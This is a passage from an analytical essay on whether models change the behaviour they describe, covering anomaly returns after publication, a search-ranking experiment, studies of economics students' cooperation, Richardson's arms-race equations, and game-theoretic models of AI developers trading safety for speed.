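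A common cause could still explain the fall, because trading became cheaper over the same decades and made mispricing easier to exploit. But in any month, some of the 97 studies were in print and others weren't, so McLean and Pontiff could remove whatever affected all the portfolios in that month. The fall after publication was still 53%. Their regression probably includes some of the "forbidden" comparisons between findings already in print, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

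The evidence on how publication affected returns is harder to attribute to other causes. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares that, according to the study, would do badly. Returns after publication were also lower where trading on the finding was cheaper and less risky. The portfolio's returns began to move more closely with those of other published portfolios and less closely with those of portfolios not yet published. Cheaper trading alone probably wouldn't cause this difference between published and unpublished portfolios.

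The effect is counterperformative because each study described a pattern in returns, and using the study weakened that pattern. The result also shows that a before-and-after comparison can establish more than MacKenzie required of it, if it has enough separate adoption dates and a period that isolates the main rival explanation.

### Randomising the order of search results

An experiment can remove common causes altogether, because chance decides who is exposed. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in a paper that borrows MacKenzie's title, *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment to find out how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging its results. This is a central question in the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service.

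They measured this as performative power, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by acting differently:

$$PP = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{E}\,\big|z_{a_0}(q) - z_a(q)\big|$$

Here $Q$ is a set of searches, $a_0$ is the platform's normal arrangement and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of alternatives. The outcome $z_a(q)$ is what the user does in search $q$ under arrangement $a$, such as whether they click a particular result. The definition uses the alternative with the largest effect, so testing any single one gives a lower bound.

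The researchers didn't need Google's cooperation because they wrote a browser extension that hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it picked an arrangement at random. It could leave the page unchanged, swap two results, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 volunteers, and 45,625 of those clicks were suitable for analysis.

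On Google, the top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%, a loss of about 44% of its clicks. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half. A one-place drop combined with advertisements and shopping boxes reduced its clicks by 66%, though this figure comes from the 3.2% of events in which shopping boxes normally appeared.

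On average, whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. If a search engine's ranking were judged by clicks alone, almost any order would therefore look right, which is a practical example of the problem with stable points. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there. So the ranking partly reflected what users wanted and partly influenced what they chose, and it took the experiment to separate these effects.

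The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the volunteers may not be typical users. The Commission's decision reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places, which is reassuring. The experiment also assumes that rearranging one search doesn't change how people behave in the next. That is reasonable for a few swapped links, but it means the results describe immediate reactions and leave out anything users might learn over months.

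Hardt and colleagues (2022) made an earlier estimate without running an experiment. In *Performative Power*, they used an observational study of search advertising to calculate that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21%.

An effect can be large for the people exposed to it but modest overall. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and 70% of those while it is among the top two results. If the site loses about 53% of those top-two visits when it is demoted, Google can redirect roughly 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). Similarly, if a model halves the gap for its users and they make up a tenth of a market, the market's average gap falls by only 5%, assuming everyone in the market starts with the same gap.

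### Too few actors

McLean and Pontiff had 97 cases, and the search experiment had tens of thousands of clicks, but many questions about performativity involve only a handful of firms or governments. Standard tests of statistical significance assume many adopters and many non-adopters, and Roth and colleagues note that these tests can perform poorly when there are few.

An exact permutation test avoids that assumption. It works like this:

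1. Calculate how much further the gap narrowed for the $k$ adopters than for the other $n-k$ actors.
2. Pretend that a different set of $k$ actors had adopted, and repeat the calculation.
3. Do this for every possible set of $k$ actors, including the real one.
4. The p-value is the share of sets that give a result at least as large as the real one.

The real set always counts as one of the possibilities, so the p-value can never be smaller than

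$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ actors from $n$.

| Adopters | Actors in total | Possible sets | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 6 | 20 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 8 | 70 | 1/70 |

Suppose two of five firms adopt a model, and their gaps fall by 7 and 8 cents while the other three hardly change. The p-value is 1/10. If the adopters' gaps had fallen by 70 and 80 cents, it would still be 1/10. Measuring the gap every day instead of every year wouldn't lower it either, because there would still be only five firms. With two rival states, one of which adopts a model, the p-value can't be lower than 1/2.

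These limits apply to a test that counts only movement toward the model. If the test also counts movement away from it, and exactly half the actors adopt the model, then swapping the adopters and non-adopters always gives an equally large result in the opposite direction. This doubles the smallest possible p-value. With four adopters among eight actors, it rises from 1/70 to 1/35.

Even these p-values depend on the actors being comparable. If one firm's gap varies a lot from year to year and another's barely changes, swapping their labels isn't a fair test. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) also runs through every possible set, but adjusts the test for such differences. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) reports that such an adjusted test performs well with at least four adopters and about as many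 non-adopters. Eight actors is therefore a sensible minimum for a test that relies on adoption alone.

Different adoption dates can make a small group more informative. If five firms adopt a model in five different years, there are 120 possible orders, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/120. This works only if every order was equally likely, which is rarely true when firms choose when to adopt.

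When there are too few actors to compare, a test of performativity has to rely mainly on evidence of how the model influenced behaviour. A rule or internal document can connect a single actor's behaviour to the model if it contains a number calculated from the model, as the margin relief for Chicago's market makers did.

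## Convergence tests on strategic behaviour

Researchers can also test choices for convergence by checking whether people who learn a model of behaviour begin to act more as it predicts. Economics students are the obvious subjects because many of their courses teach a model in which everyone pursues their own interest. Researchers can question students before and after an economics course and compare them with students taking a different subject.

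### From prices to choices

A common test of self-interest is a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | Player $2, partner $2 | Player $0, partner $3 |
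| Player defects | Player $3, partner $0 | Player $1, partner $1 |

A player earns a dollar more by defecting, whatever the partner does. If players care only about their own money and play once, they should all defect, even though both would earn more if both cooperated. The gap between this model and actual behaviour is the percentage of choices in which people cooperate.

That measure is simple, but the prediction depends on payoffs nobody observes. The experimenter sets the money but doesn't know how much the players care about each other. Suppose a player values a dollar for their partner at a fraction $w$ of a dollar for themselves. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth $2 + 2w$ and defecting is worth $3$. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth $3w$ and defecting is worth $1 + w$. Cooperating is better in both cases when $w$ is above one half. A cooperative player may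 therefore be calculating as carefully as a selfish one, but with different values. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to guess the material payoffs as well.

Choices also have no equivalent of the spreading that pulled option prices together. A market maker who sold an overpriced call made money from a trade that moved the price for everyone. A player who defects against a cooperator gains a dollar but closes only their own part of the gap, and the cooperator may go on cooperating with other people.

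Tests on strategic behaviour also have much less data than tests on option prices. Rubinstein could use every reported trade and quote for 30 shares over two years, while an experimenter may get only one or two choices from each student, and a government usually sets its defence budget once a year. But because each student chooses separately, researchers can compare those who learned the model with those who didn't. Prices don't allow this comparison, because traders on the same floor share a price whether or not they use the formula.

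### Economics majors and other students

In an early comparison published in 1981, Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people money to divide between a private account and a shared one that benefited the whole group. Graduate students in economics put 20% into the shared account, and everyone else put in 49%. But the others were high school students and undergraduates, about half of them women, while the economics graduate students were mostly men, so the difference could have come from age or sex.

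Frank and colleagues made a better comparison. Their subjects met in groups of three, and each played the game once with each of the others for real money. A random amount added to every payment kept players from working out what their partners had done. Some groups could promise each other to cooperate, though nobody could enforce the promises. In 267 games, the defection rates were as follows:

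| | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Promises allowed | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| No promises allowed | 71.8% | 47.3% |

Economics majors were closer to the model, with a gap of about 40 percentage points, compared with 61 for non-majors. After adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game, Frank and colleagues estimated that majors were 17 points more likely to defect. The standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 32 points, so this estimate is very uncertain. The difference also nearly vanished when players could make promises, which suggests that majors were not generally unwilling to cooperate.

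### Training or self-selection

Selfish people may simply be more likely to study economics. To separate this from the effect of training, Frank and colleagues compared students at different stages of their degrees, using only the games without promises. These are the percentages who cooperated:

| | First two years | Last two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 26.3% | 30.0% | +3.7 points |
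| Other students | 46.3% | 59.8% | +13.5 points |

Both groups moved away from the self-interest model, but the other students moved much further than the economics majors. The difference-in-differences estimate is that training left the majors about 10 points closer to the model than they would otherwise have been. A before-and-after comparison of the majors alone would suggest instead that economics made them slightly more cooperative.

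This estimate compares younger students with different, older students. If the most cooperative majors switched to another subject, the older majors would look less cooperative even if the courses had changed nobody. The majors were already 20 points less cooperative in their first two years, so either selection accounts for much of the difference or training works very fast.

Frank and colleagues then followed the same students through a semester. They asked two introductory microeconomics classes and an astronomy class about a business that receives ten computers and a bill for nine, and about a lost envelope containing $100. The students estimated how likely other people would be to act honestly in each case, and how likely they themselves would be. One economics teacher, whose research included game theory, heavily emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, while the other, who specialised in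 the economic development of Maoist China, emphasised it less.

By December, the shift toward less honest answers was largest in the game theorist's class, smaller in the other economics class and smallest in astronomy. One would expect this order if the model itself affected the answers. But three classes can be ranked in six ways, so this order would appear by chance one time in six if every order were equally likely. The two economics teachers also differed in many ways besides their use of the prisoner's dilemma.

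A later study, *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024), used the same design with money at stake. It found no discernible effect of four intermediate microeconomics courses on students' self-interest, or on how self-interested they thought others were. The comparison group was a nutrition course, also at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (Girardi, 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Of the 295 students enrolled, 207 completed the survey at both the start and the end of the semester. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023), the games included a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, and a trust game, which measures whether people return a favour.

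The economics students were slightly less generous at the start, and their answers changed about as much over the semester as those of the nutrition students. Girardi attributes the initial difference to selection, which is plausible, but students in intermediate microeconomics have normally taken an introductory course. If that course had already made them less generous, its effect would look like selection in the first survey. Frank and colleagues studied introductory classes, so earlier economics teaching probably affected their baseline less.

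The sample is also too small to rule out a modest effect. If the 207 students were split evenly between the two groups, and their answers at the start and end had a correlation of 0.5, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations. For a choice between cooperating and defecting, that is about 14 percentage points, which is more than the 10-point effect implied by the older study. An uneven split would widen the margin. Because there was only one nutrition class, anything else that changed its students' answers that semester would also distort the comparison.

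Still, Girardi and colleagues' result is the better evidence on the effect of one semester, because they tracked the same people and paid them according to their choices. It makes a large immediate effect unlikely, though a small effect could still build up over several years of courses.

### Expectations and real conduct

Economics courses could also increase defection by changing what students expect from others. In a questionnaire, Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they knew their partner's choice in advance:

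| | Economics students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Would defect if the partner cooperates | 18 of 31 | 34% |
| Would defect if the partner defects | 30 of 31 | 36 of 41 |

Most of the other students would match whatever their partner did. A course that taught them to expect defection could therefore lead many of them to defect without making them more selfish. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996), in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, argue that economics training works partly in this way. Girardi and colleagues' findings count against this, since the courses they studied did not noticeably change students' beliefs about others.

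*The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2018) reports that even brief exposure to the assumptions of standard economics increased self-interested behaviour. But an effect that appears so quickly may also fade quickly, or may reflect students' guesses about what the experimenter expects.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, objected that games and surveys may not show how people behave in ordinary life. They left envelopes of money in classrooms and found that people returned more of them in economics classes than in other classes. Ifcher and Zarghamee call this the only contrary evidence they knew of. The experiment measured what people did with real money, while Frank and colleagues' envelope was imaginary. But it compared classes at one time, so it can't separate training from selection either.

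Evidence on professors is similarly mixed. When Frank and colleagues surveyed 576 of them, 9.3% of economists reported giving nothing to charity, compared with 1.1% to 4.2% in other fields. Economists reported volunteering about as much as other professors and voted nearly as often.

### Poker players and solvers

Poker avoids some of these problems, because players mostly want to win money and software can calculate approximately how they should play. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* describes how programs called solvers spread after 2019, until any professional could buy one for a few hundred dollars. Professionals now memorise the solver's answers for simple, common situations.

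Nobody seems to have published a test of whether professionals' play moved closer to these answers after solvers spread, though one could be done with records of online games. A researcher would need to compare the same situations at similar stakes, since weaker players may have quit as the game got harder, which would improve average play even if nobody learned anything.

Players who exploit mistakes can also move away from equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose a player bets $100 into a $100 pot after the last card, holding either a certain winner or a worthless hand. In equilibrium, one third of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half of them. If half the bets are bluffs instead, the opponent makes the most money by calling every bet, which is further from equilibrium than calling half. The player then has a reason to bluff less, but the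 opponent profited by departing from the model.

### Richardson's equations and the Cold War

For relations between states, the longest-studied example is a model of arms races by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and physicist. He described each country's arms as a response to the other's:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two countries' levels of arms, usually measured by military spending. The coefficients $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival, $a$ and $b$ measure how much the burden of existing arms holds it back, and $g$ and $h$ represent grievances or ambitions that would lead it to arm anyway.

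If $a$ and $b$ are 0.4, $k$ and $l$ are 0.2, and $g$ and $h$ are 10, both countries' spending settles at 50. If $k$ and $l$ rise to 0.3, it settles at 100. At 0.4 or above, spending never settles, because each country's reaction is at least as strong as the burden that restrains it.

*Arms Race Models and Econometric Applications* calls Richardson's model the standard framework for empirical work on arms races, but the model has often fitted the data poorly. *Arms Race Modeling* examines twelve pairs of countries often described as in arms races. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was statistically independent.

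Attempts to model American and Soviet spending did no better. *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977), from the research organisation RAND, re-estimates a related model of the defence budgets of the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The CIA had recently issued new estimates of Soviet spending, and a newer statistical method could allow for countries reacting to each other at the same time. Neither the old method nor the new one produced estimates that could help the United States choose a strategy. The study concludes that the model may not describe very well how countries adjust.

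The revised Soviet figures may explain American budgets less well, even if they are more accurate, because American officials could respond only to what they believed the Soviet Union was spending. Shared trends are also a problem, because if both countries raised spending by 3% a year for domestic reasons, each one's budget would predict the other's almost perfectly. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) also discusses the role of expectations and whether the relationship stays the same over time. A country may arm against what it thinks its rival will do next, and a new government may react differently from the last.

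Even a good fit wouldn't show that Richardson's theory had influenced anyone. A positive $k$ means that American spending rose when Soviet spending did, whether officials had studied the equations or just counted Soviet missiles. Richardson tested his model on spending before the First World War, when no government could have learned it from him. If rivals behaved that way without the theory, the same behaviour in the Cold War isn't evidence of the theory's effect.

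None of these studies is a convergence test, because their coefficients are estimated from the same spending they are meant to explain. The RAND study comes closest to providing evidence of adoption, because its researchers wanted a model that could guide American strategy, but they found this one unsuitable.

The direction of any influence is unclear. Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. If officials had read him and heeded his warning, they might have reacted less strongly to their rivals, which would be counterperformativity.

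### Can a false theory make itself true?

In 2005, the management scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued that economic theories can become self-fulfilling even if they begin as false descriptions of people. On their account, a theory shapes how institutions are designed, the norms people follow and the language they use. A company that assumes its employees are selfish may introduce rules and bonuses that teach them to be selfish.

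In their reply, *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* (2008, published in *Organization Science* in 2009), Felin and Foss argue that theories affect reality "when they are true", or at least truer than the alternatives. They say false beliefs can have short-lived effects, but people correct them as they learn more. They point out that economists also assumed perfect rationality, and decades of teaching didn't make anyone perfectly rational. They think the Black–Scholes formula changed option prices because it came closer to what options were really worth.

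Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, accept that some theories can't fulfil themselves. For a theory to do so, people must be able to understand it and act on it, and its supporters must have enough power to change institutions to suit it. This is a good answer to the example of perfect rationality. Almost anyone can decide to defect, but nobody can foresee every consequence of every choice, even if textbooks assume that people can.

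A 1995 model by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer offers a good answer to the claim that experience corrects false beliefs. For example, suppose two firms sell a product that costs $10 to make, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output. If both understand how their output affects the price, each makes 30 units and the price is $40. If both wrongly believe they are too small to affect the price, they expand until it falls to $10, as in a competitive market. Either firm could earn more by cutting its output, but neither sees a reason to try, so the evidence that would correct their belief never appears.

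The same could happen in a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who expect each other to defect will usually both defect, and if they learn the result, it will confirm their expectations. Felin and Foss's argument works better for their own example, a bank run, because depositors can eventually find out whether the bank was sound, although a run can ruin the bank before they do.

Both sides cite the Chicago evidence, which is consistent with either view. Ferraro and colleagues stress that the formula fitted badly at first and more closely once traders had printed sheets and software. Felin and Foss can reply that the sheets helped traders find the right prices, and even MacKenzie agrees that a badly wrong formula could not have lasted.

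The student studies are a more direct test, because no arbitrageur punishes people for believing that others are selfish. That belief was often false, since students outside economics cooperated in 61% of their choices. If courses had made students defect much more, Ferraro and colleagues would have had a clear example of an inaccurate description becoming more accurate. Frank and colleagues' results give some support to this view, but Girardi and colleagues' results favour Felin and Foss, at least for a single semester. Ferraro and colleagues concede that self-selection might explain most of the difference between economics students and others, citing a Swiss field experiment in which business students gave less to needy students from the start of their studies.

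Felin and Foss also predict, citing research in social psychology, that the effects of other people's expectations are strongest in laboratories and fade over time in ordinary settings. Neither semester-long study tested this, since both stopped when the course did. If students had been randomly assigned to a course built on the self-interest model or to one without it, a follow-up a year later could show whether any difference lasted.

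## What AI race models predict in measurable terms

The self-interest model simply predicts that everybody will defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In race models, how much safety a developer should give up usually depends on how capable its rivals are, how much it would mind losing to them and what it knows about them. Race models also differ in their predictions, so a researcher has to specify one before asking whether developers have moved toward it.

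### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out a model that several later ones extend. It works as follows:

1. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$. Chance decides it, and every value is equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds the first powerful AI.
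4. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

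The limit $\mu$ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes who wins if $\mu$ is 10. If $\mu$ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully cautious rival by taking no precautions.

To find the equilibrium, suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

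$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety, and the same limit applies to the next two formulas.

When each team knows its own capability $x$ but not the others', it chooses

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{e(n-1)+1}$$

Strong teams are more careful, because they will probably win without taking risks.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends only on its lead $\Delta$ over the second-ranked team:

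$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The second team can always try to win by cutting precautions, so the leader has to keep its score high enough that the attempt isn't worth the risk. When its lead is small, the leader can therefore take few precautions itself.

For example, suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity and $\mu$ are both 1:

| What the teams know | Stronger team's safety | Weaker team's safety | Scores | Chance of disaster |
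|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.00 | 50% |
| Their own capability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 and 0.25 | 60% |
| Both capabilities | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 70% |

In the last case, the weaker team takes no precautions, since losing would be as bad for it as a disaster. The stronger team wins the tie, but it would lose if it took any more precautions.

### Rivals, enmity and knowledge

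The example covers one pair of capabilities. Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster, which the formulas put at these levels:

| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
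| $\mu$ of 3 instead of 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher $\mu$. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when teams have private information. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the strongest is weak. If enmity is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

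The model's best-known result is about how information affects danger. Under its formulas, knowing nothing about capabilities never makes the race more dangerous, but once teams know their own, learning about their rivals' can make it safer, as in the third row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Only for certain values of enmity and $\mu$ does the model predict that publishing capabilities makes developers cut safety, and nobody has a way to measure either.

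### Races that luck can decide

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, which again are capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1) + \exp(mk_2)}$$

The parameter $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A leader who is ahead by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if $m$ is 1, 86% if $m$ is 6, and more than 99% if $m$ is 20. The 2013 model is the limiting case in which $m$ is infinite.

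Risk is generally higher in more decisive races, because states gain more by giving up safety. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9 and $\mu$ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information until $m$ reaches 6.

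Even beyond that point, openness may not do much harm. For the same enmity and $\mu$, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is private or public. Openness is clearly worse only when $\mu$ is larger. When $\mu$ is 3, for example, the risk is 27% with public information and 13% with private.

Four historical races illustrate the theory, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. In the 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles, and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans were responding to a Soviet lead that didn't exist, which is a useful warning for anyone who wants to measure a "gap in capability". The four races are weak evidence for the model because each category has only one case, the researchers already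 knew how each case had turned out, and the number of missiles a country builds is a poor measure of how carefully it builds them.

The models also disagree about how the size of the lead affects safety. In the 2013 model, a bigger lead never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy a risky technology before learning to control it. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, it finds that a bigger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

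### Near and distant prizes

In both of these models, developers choose their safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers tend to copy whatever has worked for others. An unsafe developer moves $s$ times as fast as a safe one (here $s$ is a speed, not a safety level), but has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its gains.

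When the final prize is close and much larger than what developers earn along the way, the payoffs are easy to work out. An unsafe developer finishes $s$ times as fast and keeps its winnings with probability $1-p$, so per round the prize is worth $s(1-p)$ times as much to it as to a safe developer. It takes the whole prize from a safe rival and splits it with an unsafe one. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the payoffs are as follows, with the prize worth 1 to a safe developer who wins it alone:

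| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |

When the risk $p$ is 20%, everyone is better off if everyone is unsafe. At 60%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 90%, a developer with a safe rival does best to be safe too. Developers as a group do better by all being safe when $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/s$, or 33% here. But Han and colleagues find that developers who copy successful rivals adopt safety only when $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/(3s)$, or 78%. Between these two values, the model predicts that developers will be unsafe even though they would all be better off being safe.

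When the prize is far off, developers' earnings in each round matter more, and safe strategies do much better. The same rivals, with unchanged technology and enmity, could therefore act safely for years and then start taking risks as the prize got closer. Han and colleagues also conclude that, for some low risks, society would gain from more risk-taking while the prize is distant.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested a version of this race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, and the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. If the 78% threshold applied to this game, behaviour should have changed a lot between 60% and 90%, but they found no significant difference.

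Players' choices seemed to depend on their rivals. In the two fullest versions of Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis, which covered 338 people, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round by 80–90%, with other factors at their baseline. Players who had fallen behind also tended to be less safe. This is the headline result, but the evidence for it is weaker because it was statistically significant in only one of the two versions. Neither finding was among their preregistered hypotheses.

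An evolutionary model could still reproduce the overall pattern with an added strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the opponent, and with players who imitate success only weakly and often switch strategies at random. A convergence test would have to keep the added strategy and the amount of noise fixed.

### Money, restraint and warnings

Developers have far more money and computing power than they did a few years ago, but that may not be a sign of a race, according to a model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always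 brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. In a crowded market, the extra resources increase the risk. Firms with few competitors may use them to become safer as well as faster, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school.

Predictions also differ on what happens when one developer slows down. According to UChicago Harris, if one developer credibly commits to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one lab's restraint doesn't slow the race, because every other lab still gains as much from speeding up. Only a common rule has much effect. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule would lengthen it to 69 months.

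Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take a position between these in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research proceeds at a fixed speed, and a shared disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. If the disaster risk is constant whenever they are ahead, both firms do better by keeping pace when that risk is above 5% a year, because the expected loss from a disaster then outweighs the gain from faster growth.

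The firms' preferences alone do not determine what they will do. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and that racing stops being one when the risk is high. In between, racing and pacing (holding back) are both equilibria, because each firm will do what it expects the other to do. The model then makes no single prediction, and the outcome depends on what the firms believe about each other. If publishing a model could ever lead developers to race, it would be in this middle range, by changing those beliefs.

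They also reach the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break an understanding to go slowly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem in which firms would stop if their rivals stopped, but can't observe each other well enough and end up in a war of attrition.

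*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* explains why a clear warning of danger might not lead AI labs to act. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that reacts to a warning may fall behind, so both wait for stronger evidence than they otherwise would. Sharing the evidence doesn't necessarily help, because a rival may suspect that the lab is exaggerating.

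Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next system is dangerous. A test raises the alarm 80% of the time if the system is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. If a lab runs one test and reports an alarm, its rival's estimate should rise to 31%. But if the lab may have run ten independent tests and reported only the alarming ones, at least one alarm was likely whether or not the system is dangerous. The rival's estimate should then rise only to about 11%, so it can reasonably carry on as before. The model's remedy is for rivals to be nearly able to check the evidence themselves.

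*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would change little unless it also changed the payoffs, and that it could even speed up the race. In contrast, a higher risk favours going slowly in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### When racing is a mistake

Most of these models assume that developers know their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, thinks they may not. Many groups are building AI as fast as they can, but she argues that this doesn't show that going fast is the best choice even for a selfish developer. They may be like cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing what is inside.

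Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about states in *The Manhattan Trap*. A government might race to superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage. But they argue that if the advantage would be decisive, a race also makes war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely.

The best reply comes from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in which firms sometimes race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that stays out still suffers if a rival causes a disaster, so it may do better by trying to win. Whether it does depends on how much danger it adds. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% if a rival goes ahead alone and 50% if both race, and that each racer is equally likely to win. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth −2 to everyone. Staying out is then worth −0.8 and racing −0.75,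 so racing is slightly better. If a disaster is worth −3 instead, staying out is worth −1.2 and racing −1.25, so staying out is slightly better and Grace is right.

So her argument doesn't show that developers are mistaken, only that we can't tell from their speed whether they are. If they are mistaken, a race model could predict their conduct well while being wrong about what they stand to gain. Ferraro and colleagues had such a case in mind when they argued that a false theory can make itself true. Traders who relied on a badly wrong option formula would have lost money until they dropped it, but a developer who is wrong about the payoffs of a race may not discover the error before the disaster.

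### From models to measurements

The claim that developers are racing is too vague to test, because almost anything they do is compatible with it. Rapid progress could instead come from cheaper chips or strong demand, and a monopolist might move just as fast. A pause doesn't refute the claim, since in the 2013 model a developer with a large lead can pause without losing the race. A developer that spends more on safety could also be racing, if it has few rivals and plenty of money.

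A testable prediction has to specify how safety effort changes when something else changes. The table lists the main candidates. The stand-ins are suggestions, and some are much rougher than others.

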